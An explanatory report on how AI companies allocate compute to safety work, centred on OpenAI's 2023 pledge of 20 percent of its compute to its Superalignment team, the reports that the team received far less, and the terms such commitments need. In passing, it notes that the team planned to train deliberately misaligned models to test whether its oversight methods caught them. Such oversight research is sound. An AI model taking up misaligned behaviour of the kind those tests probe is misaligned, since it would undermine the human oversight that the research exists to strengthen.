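# Protected budgets and compute commitments for AI safety work

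## How AI companies divide their compute, and why safety's part is easy to cut

Protected budgets and compute commitments are arrangements in which an AI company sets aside money or computing power for safety work and makes it hard to take them back. Safety work means research and testing intended to make AI models less likely to cause harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely decide for themselves how much goes to this work, and they decide again every few months. OpenAI, for instance, allocates compute in quarterly rounds and takes requests for extra "flex compute" in between. OpenAI also made the best-known attempt to bind such decisions in 2023, when it promised safety work 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, but it reportedly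 did not deliver it.

A ring-fenced budget is money or compute that a company may use only for a stated purpose. A floor is a minimum amount or share for that purpose, which the company may exceed. A resource is fungible if its owner can easily switch it from one use to another.

### What compute is and where it goes

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. They usually count it in chip-hours, one chip running for one hour. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, compares companies' compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier, and that Anthropic probably had a million or more. Both companies rent most of their chips from cloud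 providers.

The economist Gan (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The first is serving customers, which engineers call inference: running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The third is safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so a chip running a safety experiment is not earning revenue or helping to build the next model.

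No company publishes its compute in exactly these three parts. The closest figures come from Anthropic's accounts. Gan calculates from them that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers research, model development, internal use and free users, and includes an unspecified amount for safety work.

### One pool, and not enough of it

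Those accounts appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which it filed on October 26, 2026, before first selling shares to the public. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". The company uses this pool to serve customers, supply its own staff, do research, and build new models. It plans and assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

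In a pool like that, a company can move chips from a safety experiment to a training run by changing the schedule, without dismissing anyone, breaking a contract or altering its published accounts. Staff are harder to redirect, since a specialist in testing models for deception can't quickly become a sales engineer. Chips aren't perfectly interchangeable either. Anthropic warns in the same filing that, if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. But Gan's example of this is chips built for training that are left over once training ends. Safety research and capability research are much less distinct than training and inference, and an observer who can tell training from inference may still be unable to tell which kind of research a job belongs to.

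Fungibility matters more because chips are scarce. Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30 percent that year. Companies can't quickly end the shortage by spending more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, but some of that capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031. Most of the chips available this quarter come from deals signed earlier, so in the short run, giving one team more compute leaves less for the others.

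Scarcity affects the case each team can make for getting chips. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If paying customers used no more than 27 percent of that compute, as they did over the half-year, then each dollar of compute spent on serving them brought in more than seven dollars of revenue. A product manager can cite that figure, although it is a rough average and overstates the product side's contribution, because nobody would pay for the models without the research behind them. Capability researchers have no such figure, but they can point to rivals, and Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic already turns away some paying demand to keep chips for research. The safety team has to argue from harm that may never occur, and that nobody will observe if the team's work succeeds.

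The safety team's share is also small. Anthropic estimates its own at about 6 percent of research compute, based on one week of best-effort labels. At that level, moving one percentage point to other research would take a sixth of the safety team's chips and give everyone else about 1 percent more. Such a small gain is a reason to leave safety's share alone, and it also means that protecting that share would take little from the rest of the company. The danger comes when a launch is short by about that many chips and the safety team has them.

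### The commitment problem

A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a plan that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out, and nothing binds the planner to it.

Suppose that moving the safety team's chips to a product launch would earn the company an amount B this quarter. The move also raises the probability of a serious accident by p. The accident would cost L in total, of which the company itself would bear only a fraction c, and because it lies some years off the company discounts it by a factor d. Diverting the chips then pays, for the company, whenever

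B > c × p × d × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that B is $50 million, p is one in a thousand, L is $100 billion, d is 0.8, and the company would bear a fifth of the loss. The right-hand side is then $16 million, so the company gains by diverting. If the company had to bear the whole loss, the right-hand side would be $80 million, and it would lose by diverting. Even then, it could divert by mistake, because it will know B within weeks but has to estimate p, and a manager under pressure can estimate it too low.

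When a company promises compute for safety work, B is still hypothetical, and the promise immediately brings recruits and goodwill. By the time a quarter arrives when diverting the compute is tempting, the company has already collected those benefits. Even a company that made the promise sincerely may break it, because it has to resist more than once. If each quarter has an independent one-in-ten chance of a launch that makes diversion worthwhile, a four-year promise has a 0.9^16, or about 19 percent, chance of lasting all sixteen quarters.

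Concern for its reputation discourages a company from making cuts to safety work, and may sometimes be enough to prevent them. According to its filing, Anthropic has delayed some releases, and has offered some models only on a limited basis at first, to give its safety measures time to catch up. That presumably cost it revenue. But customers and journalists who notice a delayed release don't notice when a cluster of chips is reassigned from safety work. A company that assesses its compute only in total may not have a clear record of the change either.

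Companies may also have good reasons to move compute away from safety work. A safety team may have too few people to use its chips, or the company may need them more urgently to fix a newly discovered flaw in a product. A drawback of commitments is that any strict enough to prevent every transfer would also prevent these.

### Financial pressure and workplace injuries

AI companies don't yet keep accounts that would show cuts to safety compute, so most of the evidence on how financial pressure affects safety comes from older industries. The best-measured outcome in those industries is worker injuries.

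In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to the financial accounts of the firms that owned each workplace. Their sample has 43,721 yearly observations from 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009, and excludes financial firms and regulated utilities. The main test compares each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for trends in its industry and state. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, the injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 percent of its average, or 6.5 percent for injuries that made the worker miss at least a day. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which counts against the idea that injuries were driving firms into debt. But the link between injuries and a firm's cash disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only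 with themselves. They also warn against reading the debt result as strong evidence of cause.

For better evidence, Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons plausibly unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 let firms bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 hurt firms with a lot of debt falling due. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses. In each case, they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and found that more cash was associated with fewer injuries. For a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, the effects were 8.7, 11.9 and 8.4 percent of the average injury rate. All three tests have flaws. The two groups in the credit-freeze test were on different trends before the freeze, and the oil test had only 150 affected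 workplaces belonging to 19 firms. The agreement among the three tests is more persuasive than any one result, but the exact percentages depend on rough estimates of each shock's size.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's injury rate was associated with a 6.1 percent fall in its value. If the injuries caused even part of that fall, firms short of money were cutting something they would have benefited from keeping. Wardlaw's explanation, quoted in Insurance Journal (2016), is that injuries have long-term costs but "on a quarter-to-quarter basis, those debts have to be paid". This closely resembles the commitment problem, except that the short-term pressure comes from a debt payment rather than a product launch.

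Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used federal safety records from 2002 to 2011 to compare injuries at firms that just met stock analysts' earnings forecasts with injuries at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. A firm that exactly meets its forecast, or beats it by no more than two cents a share, is more likely than others to have strained to get there. The sample covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly observations of workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 workers in the first group and 3.69 in the rest. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

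The study also examined how this pressure might lead to injuries. Among the companies under pressure, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where output per worker had risen. Discretionary spending is a proxy here, because companies don't report what they spend on safety. Pressure from analysts' forecasts also isn't randomly assigned, and a badly run company might both barely meet its forecast and injure more people.

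What I'd call the most useful result for the design of safeguards is where the link weakened.

Among strained firms, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower where unions were strong and 4.8 percent lower in states where accidents raise insurance premiums more. Firms that depended on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record, also did better. In each case, someone outside management made injuries expensive right away. Later research found, however, that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies. Buyouts usually add debt, so this result does not fit easily with Cohn and Wardlaw's findings. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that the new owners no longer had forecasts to meet and wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer.

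### Texas City

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows more of the steps between a budget cut and an accident. On March 23, 2005, workers overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. Flammable liquid shot out of an attached drum that vented into the open air, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending across its refineries soon after BP acquired the site in 1999. The refinery then cut the number of control board operators in the area from two to one, and in 2003 gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A hazard review that year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but BP never acted on it. The refinery also reduced training. Cost discouraged managers from replacing the drum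 with a flare system, which the board concluded would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. In 2004, after several internal audits had warned of serious problems, executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25 percent. Merritt (2007), who chaired the board, told Congress that the site had a "checkbook mentality" in which managers spent the money on hand and did not increase the budget to address the risks they had identified.

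BP disputed this account. Its spokesman said, according to EHS Today's *CSB*, that the company's own investigation had not named budget decisions as a root cause. He also said that spending at the refinery had risen from 2001 to 2004. The board agreed that maintenance spending had risen (by 33 percent between 2002 and 2004, the NZ Herald reported) but attributed much of the increase to unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures. A refinery may spend more each year on repairs while neglecting prevention, so a rising total is weak evidence that safety is well funded.

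The board also faulted BP's executives for relying too heavily on injury statistics. They worked to reduce slips, falls and vehicle accidents while the plant kept deteriorating. They had also cut spending without assessing how the cuts would affect safety, so the board recommended that regulators require a safety review of budget reductions.

### How far this carries over to AI

The injury studies suggest that work with slow and uncertain benefits tends to suffer when money is tight or a target is close. AI safety research is work of that kind, and Anthropic may come under both pressures. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company owes fixed sums for compute while its customers can leave at any time, which puts it in a position similar to that of a firm with heavy debt. Once its shares trade, analysts will publish earnings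 forecasts that it may feel pressure to meet. Its structure offers some protection, since the founders will control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The company also has a legal duty to balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects, but that duty sets no minimum for safety work.

The size of these effects doesn't transfer to AI companies. Injuries are common enough to count every year, and employers bear part of their cost through insurance, lawsuits and wages. Catastrophes caused by AI models would leave no such yearly record, and most of the loss would fall on other people, so the temptation to cut safety work could well be stronger than in a factory. But some safety work makes models more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and a leading AI company may be shorter of chips than of cash. The studies also inferred cuts to safety budgets from accidents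 rather than measuring the budgets directly.

Texas City is more relevant to rare disasters, though it is a single case and the company disputed the cause. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it tracked harms that are easy to count, such as offensive answers, and took improvement there as a sign that the risk of losing control of a model was also falling.

### Five ways to make a cut harder

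Safety's share of compute can also shrink without anyone ordering a cut. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, so a team that kept the same number of chips would have ended the year with about a quarter of its former share. The protections below address different kinds of loss, and a company can combine them.

| Device | How it works | The cut it should stop |
|---|---|---|
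| Fixed share | The company promises safety a percentage of a stated total, usually as a floor | Dilution, when total compute grows and safety's amount does not |
| Restricted account | Money or chips sit in a ring-fenced budget that other teams cannot draw on | Quiet transfers within the pool, including of whatever the safety team leaves unspent |
| Control over who may cut | A reduction needs the consent of someone other than the managers who would gain from it | A cut that one executive orders alone to meet a deadline |
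| Multi-year lock | The commitment binds through several budget rounds | A cut at the next round, after a bad quarter or before a big launch |
| Outside enforcement | A regulator, court or contract partner can penalise a breach | An open breach that the company considers worth the embarrassment |

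## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI's promise used two of these devices, a fixed share and a multi-year lock. No restricted account held the chips, nobody outside management could block a cut, and no regulator or contract partner could penalise a breach. People familiar with the team that OpenAI formed to use the compute say it received far less than 20 percent, while OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. Both claims could be literally true, because the most generous reading of the promise is worth about forty times as much as the least generous one.

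### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI made the promise on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). They announced a new team, led by the two of them, to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Existing training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and Sutskever and Leike expected this to stop working once models became smarter than the people judging them. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

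The promise appears twice in the post. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it committed the same 20 percent to the problem of superintelligence alignment and gave a period for it, "over the next four years". Sutskever and Leike called the new team their "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. They also wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work at OpenAI" on making current models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. These two statements are the best evidence on what counts towards the 20 percent, which OpenAI and its critics later disagreed about.

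The research plan depended on compute, and probably needed more of it later than at the start. The team intended to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. It had to find a way to train the system on tasks too hard for people to grade, and then check the trained system for hidden problems. It also planned to train misaligned models to test whether its methods could catch them. Once the system worked, the team would use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale.

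The promise was also useful for hiring. The post invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, and Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He left out the words "secured to date", which limit the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a share of all the compute the company would have in that time.

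### Ten and a half months

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said he regretted his part and left the board. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, never went back to work and had no role in directing the team after that, although he didn't formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence.

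Leike resigned the same week Sutskever left. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's wider research. The team had lasted about ten and a half months of its planned four years.

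Leike explained his departure publicly, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He also wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute and it was getting harder and harder" to do the research. This is the strongest published evidence that the team was short of chips, since Leike led the team and risked something by criticising his former employer. But he gave no figures and did not mention the 20 percent in that passage, and the team could have struggled for compute even if OpenAI had given it everything it promised.

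### Reports of what the team received

The claim that OpenAI fell far short of the promise comes from anonymous sources. Four days after Leike's statement, Kahn reported in Fortune that six people familiar with the team's work had told him the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got its compute through the same quarterly budget as everyone else.

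The sources also said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for flex compute, even though the team's total was far below 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among the others who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

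Kahn's sources wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back shares this way and that he was embarrassed by the clause, which the company was removing. The clause makes the sources' reason for anonymity believable, and it may also have kept others quiet. But people close to a team that has just lost its funding and its leaders are likely to take its side. Still, all six sources agreed on the main point, which matches what Leike wrote publicly.

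A specific figure came out in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation drew on internal memos by several OpenAI staff, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow and Marantz reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. OpenAI has not published the allocation records that would confirm or refute this. Some of the same people may have spoken to both magazines, so the two reports support each other less than independent measurements would.

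The age of the hardware matters because newer chips do more work per hour. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 2 percent of a company's chip-hours, all on old chips, would get only about 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. A company could meet a target set in chip-hours by giving the team old machines that no other team wants.

### How much 20 percent could be

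One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate its 20 percent. It might have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or just 1 or 2 percent a year for the first three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

These readings lead to very different amounts because OpenAI's compute was growing quickly. As an illustration, let 100 units be the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, running for one year. If the company's total triples every year, it has 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, or 4,000 altogether. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 20 units a year, which is 20 percent of OpenAI's compute in the first year but 0.7 percent in the fourth.

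| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 | 20% |
| 20 percent of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 | 2% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 | 0.5% |
| 2 percent of the 2023 amount for three years, then 14 percent | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.5% |

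The last two rows treat the promise as a fixed amount, equal to a fifth of one year's compute at the 2023 level, which OpenAI can deliver at any pace within four years. In the back-loaded version, the team gets most of its units in the final year, when they still amount to only half a percent of the company's compute.

The first row shows the promise as many people remember it. That version fits the words "secured to date" only if OpenAI had by then signed contracts for the chips it would use in later years. This is plausible, since AI companies reserve capacity well in advance, and "secured" could reasonably include capacity under contract. The base would then be larger than 100 units, perhaps much larger, but OpenAI has never published its size.

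OpenAI's compute may have grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it multiplied by about 4.25 during 2025. If it had grown at that rate throughout, 20 units a year would be 4.7 percent of the total in the second year, 1.1 percent in the third and 0.3 percent in the fourth. Over the four years, they would be 0.8 percent of OpenAI's compute.

By the same estimates, OpenAI could now keep the promise with a small fraction of its compute. If it had 400,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, and its compute had been growing 3 to 4.25 times a year, it would have had about 45,000 to 77,000 in July 2023. A fifth of that for four years is between 36,000 and 62,000 chip-years, which the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply in eight to thirteen days. This is a rough extrapolation, and it would be too low if "secured" included chips on order. Even so, a company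 whose compute is growing this fast has a strong reason to postpone a promise fixed at an old level, because each year of delay reduces the share of its compute needed to keep it. The delay hurts the researchers, who can make little use of compute that arrives after their team has gone.

Whether OpenAI was already behind when it dissolved the team also depends on how the promise is read. Over ten and a half months, an even schedule of 20 units a year would have provided about 17 units, and one of 5 units a year a little over 4. If the team received 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 amount, it got between 0.9 and 1.7 units. If the total was instead growing smoothly towards three times its starting level, the same percentages come to between 1.5 and 2.9 units. In either case OpenAI was behind on both even schedules, by a factor of at least six on the 20-unit one. It was roughly on track on the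 back-loaded schedule, which allows for 1 or 2 percent a year at first.

Providing most of the compute later could have made technical sense, because the team planned to use most of it only after building an automated researcher. But this argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had given the team a schedule or granted the smaller requests it was already making.

### OpenAI's reply

Two months after Fortune's report, five senators wrote to Altman in a US Senate letter (2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not. OpenAI could therefore avoid giving a number by answering yes.

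Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators at the end of July that the company continued to uphold the commitment over multiple years, as NDTV (2024) reported. He wrote that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. Altman repeated this on social media the next day. Some critics accused OpenAI of rewriting the promise after the fact, and the wording did change in several ways.

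| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 percent | At least 20 percent | At least 20 percent |
| Base | Compute secured to date | Computing resources the company had secured | "The computing resources" |
| Period | The next four years | A multi-year period | None given |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety | Safety efforts across the whole company |

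The later versions are stronger in one respect, because "at least" makes the fixed share a minimum, but they are otherwise looser. Altman's version includes no deadline and no date for the compute total on which the share is based. A reader could therefore think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, while the company could still calculate the share from its much smaller July 2023 total.

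OpenAI has a point about the team. The fuller version of the promise commits the 20 percent to the problem of superintelligence alignment and mentions other teams that would help solve it, although the announcement's opening paragraph links the compute to the new group. Compute that another OpenAI team used for that problem would fairly count toward the promise. This also limits what the anonymous accounts can prove, because Kahn's sources described the compute that one team received, which may have been less than the company used on the whole problem.

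But OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that the new effort came on top of its existing work on the safety of current models, so counting work such as testing ChatGPT for bias or stopping its misuse towards the 20 percent would contradict the announcement. For OpenAI to keep its promise as written, other teams would need to have used a lot of compute on controlling superintelligence, or to do so before July 2027. OpenAI may be able to show this, but it has not published figures that do.

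OpenAI may have since loosened the purpose of the commitment further. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company that counts safety-adjacent work can reach almost any percentage, because much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it safer in some sense.

OpenAI also had reasons for moving the team's work into the rest of the company. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They wanted to learn more from models under development and rely less on theory about future ones. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can test their ideas on it sooner and are more likely to see their methods adopted. A separate team may also be easier to deprive of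 compute, since its leaders have to negotiate for all of it and no product depends on their work.

These are reasonable arguments about how to organise research, and none of them requires giving that research less compute. The reorganisation would have been consistent with the promise if OpenAI had moved the team's share of compute along with its people, but without a separate budget, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had. Merging the team also made the company-wide reading of the promise harder to check, because safety experiments now shared compute allocations with the research around them.

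### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Several people with knowledge of OpenAI's safety work testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Reports of the testimony on safety include no figure for the team's compute, but some of the testimony is relevant to the dispute.

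Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. When OpenAI's lawyers asked whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony supports the claim about commercial pressure, but she was on a different team, and it doesn't show how much compute the Superalignment team received. The newspaper also reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that the team would close, months after it had closed according to the other reports.

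Sutskever testified that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This suggests he had not decided that the work needed less compute than he first thought, though one would expect the team's former leader to consider its work important.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, described a range of groups working on safety at the company. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that about 200 people worked on safety, including an alignment team, a team that tests models and builds their safeguards, and another that assesses severe risks. So OpenAI continued its safety work after it dissolved the Superalignment team. But the headcount is little evidence of how much compute that work receives, and most of the groups Kolter described seem to work on the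 safety of current models, which the 2023 announcement had treated as separate from the Superalignment team's work.

The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. His claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission and its shift toward profit, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its promise on compute.

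### Why the team got so little

If the anonymous accounts are right, the vague wording made it easier for OpenAI to give the team so little compute. Managers who turned down a request for chips could tell themselves that the company still had more than three years to catch up. But vagueness can't be the main cause, because an executive who wanted the team to have its 20 percent could easily have written a schedule, either in July 2023 or when the team began to complain. It seems more likely that the terms stayed vague because nobody who controlled the chips wanted them to be precise.

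The budget process was a more serious weakness, because OpenAI did not in effect ring-fence the compute it had publicly promised. The announcement named two people to lead the team but did not name anyone responsible for supplying its compute. Afterwards, according to Kahn, the team competed for chips like any other group. The executives who decided on its requests were also responsible for OpenAI's models and products.

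In such a system, a team's share depends on how well its leaders can argue for it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win those arguments, and five of them said the shortages got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. This fits Leike's statement in May 2024 that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months.

But one source disagreed, saying the trouble had been there from the beginning. The two accounts overlap, since a problem that gets worse must already have existed in some form, but they differ over how much of the trouble Sutskever's standing explains. He testified at the trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he was already considering it when he announced the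 20 percent. Nothing suggests that Altman knew, but the team relied on Sutskever to get its chips, and his position was less secure than it appeared.

If most sources are right, the promise depended on one man's position in the company. It was even weaker if the dissenting source is right, because even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get the compute. In both cases the team had to argue for its compute, which the promise was meant to make unnecessary.

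Leike and Campbell both point to commercial demand as the explanation, which fits the incentives of any AI company when chips are scarce. But there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect. None of the reports traces the chips the safety team was refused to a particular product, and some may have gone to training the next model instead. The safety team would have gone without them either way, but the difference matters for designing a safeguard, because a rule that protected safety research only against demand from customers would still let capability researchers take its compute.

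An explanation less damaging to OpenAI is that the team was too small to use so much compute. On the rough estimate above, a fifth of the company's chips in July 2023 would have equaled 9,000 to 15,000 H100s, or 360 to 600 for each of the 25 people on the team at the end. A new group might well need a year or more before it could use that many productively. This could justify a slow start, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI refused requests the team did make. There is also no sign that the company set the unused compute aside for later.

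OpenAI could have foreseen these pressures in 2023, since companies often have executives who fall out, launches that need more chips and new teams that grow slowly. But it gave no one else a way to notice that it was falling behind. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified that even the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice reported. Outsiders had less information and learned of the alleged shortfall only after the team had gone. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI has published neither the size of the July 2023 base nor a running total of the compute it has delivered.

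## What a fixed share must specify, and whether it adds to safety work

OpenAI reportedly never told its safety team how to calculate the 20 percent, and it left other terms open too. A company promising a share of its compute must settle at least seven terms before anyone can carry out the promise or check it: the base, the period, the quality of the chips, whether other teams may interrupt safety jobs, whether unused hours carry over, who receives the share, and what happens in a shortage. Even a promise that settles all of them may add nothing to safety work if the company would have done as much without it.

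### The base and the period

The base is the total from which the company takes its percentage. The model in Gan starts with a company that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. That company could truthfully announce that safety gets 5 percent of all compute or 9 percent of research compute, but the two promises would give different amounts if the split changed. A promise of 9 percent of research compute would prevent capability research from taking over safety's share of the research total. But if serving customers grew to 70 percent of compute, the same promise would guarantee safety only 2.7 percent of all compute.

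Using all compute as the base avoids this, but the company then has to decide whether "all" includes any chips it has on order, rents to others, or lets its own staff use to run coding assistants. It also has to decide whether to recalculate the total each quarter. If it freezes the total on the day of the promise, as OpenAI seems to have done, the percentage becomes a fixed amount.

The period over which the share is averaged matters because a company can delay safety work for months and still meet the average. If its total compute stays level, it can meet an annual average of 10 percent by giving safety nothing until October and 40 percent for the last three months. Researchers would gain little from compute concentrated this way, since they need the results of one experiment to design the next. Delay also increases risk in Gan's model, where safety knowledge lowers all later risk, so knowledge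 gained early protects against more.

But a daily or weekly minimum would make it impossible for a team to use a third of its yearly hours on one three-week training run and almost none the month after, as it may need to do. A quarterly minimum, with permission to borrow from the next quarter, would allow such a run and still prevent most of the delay.

### Chip quality and interruptions

Suppose a company has 50,000 new chips and 50,000 old ones, and an old chip does a third of the work of a new one. It gives the safety team 10,000 old chips. Other teams can take these chips whenever they need them, which pauses the safety team's jobs 40 percent of the time.

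| What the company counts | Safety | Whole company | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Work, in new-chip equivalents | 3,333 | 66,667 | 5% |
| Work after interruptions | 2,000 | 66,667 | 3% |

The company can announce 10 percent without making a false statement. To give safety 10 percent of its computing work using old chips, it would have to allocate 20,000 of them, or about 33,000 if the interruptions continued.

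Even 3 percent is a little high, because a job that stops loses the work done since it last saved its progress. If a job saves every hour and other teams stop it once in every five hours of running, it loses half an hour each time on average, or a tenth of its running time, which lowers the share to 2.7 percent. Some work is affected more than average, because a large model may not fit in the memory of older chips at all, and chips scattered over several sites are little use for one big experiment.

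The general formula multiplies the number of chips of each type by their speed and by the fraction of time they are available, and then adds up the types:

effective share = (chips × speed × availability, summed for safety) ÷ (the same sum for the whole company)

Chip speeds are hard to compare because an old chip may be a third as fast as a new one at one task and half as fast at another. The company could choose a standard test and publish the results. A simpler solution is to give safety teams the same mix of chips as everyone else. In the example, 5,000 new chips and 5,000 old ones would do exactly 10 percent of the work, whatever the ratio of their speeds. The company could handle interruptions similarly, by giving safety jobs the same priority as capability research.

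### Recipients, unused hours and shortages

A company that promises the share to a named team can end the promise by dissolving the team. If it promises the share to a purpose instead, any department can say it serves that purpose, and no specific person is entitled to complain when the hours aren't delivered. The company can avoid both problems by promising the share to a purpose and naming a person to hold the account, with a rule for who takes over if that person leaves.

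Unused compute hours are harder to protect than unused money because chip-hours can't be stored. To carry hours over, the company has to supply them from later capacity, and how much it supplies depends on whether it owes a number of hours or a share of its compute. Suppose the safety team leaves 1 percent of the company's compute unused this year, and the company's total triples by next year. Making up the same number of hours, on similar chips, would take a third of a percent of next year's compute, whereas making up one percentage point would take three times the original hours. Owing a number of hours therefore gives the company a reason to delay, as OpenAI's fixed promise did. The company would have no such reason if it owed percentage points, but the amount owed might grow until the company couldn't supply it without stopping other work, so it would be wise to cap what carries over.

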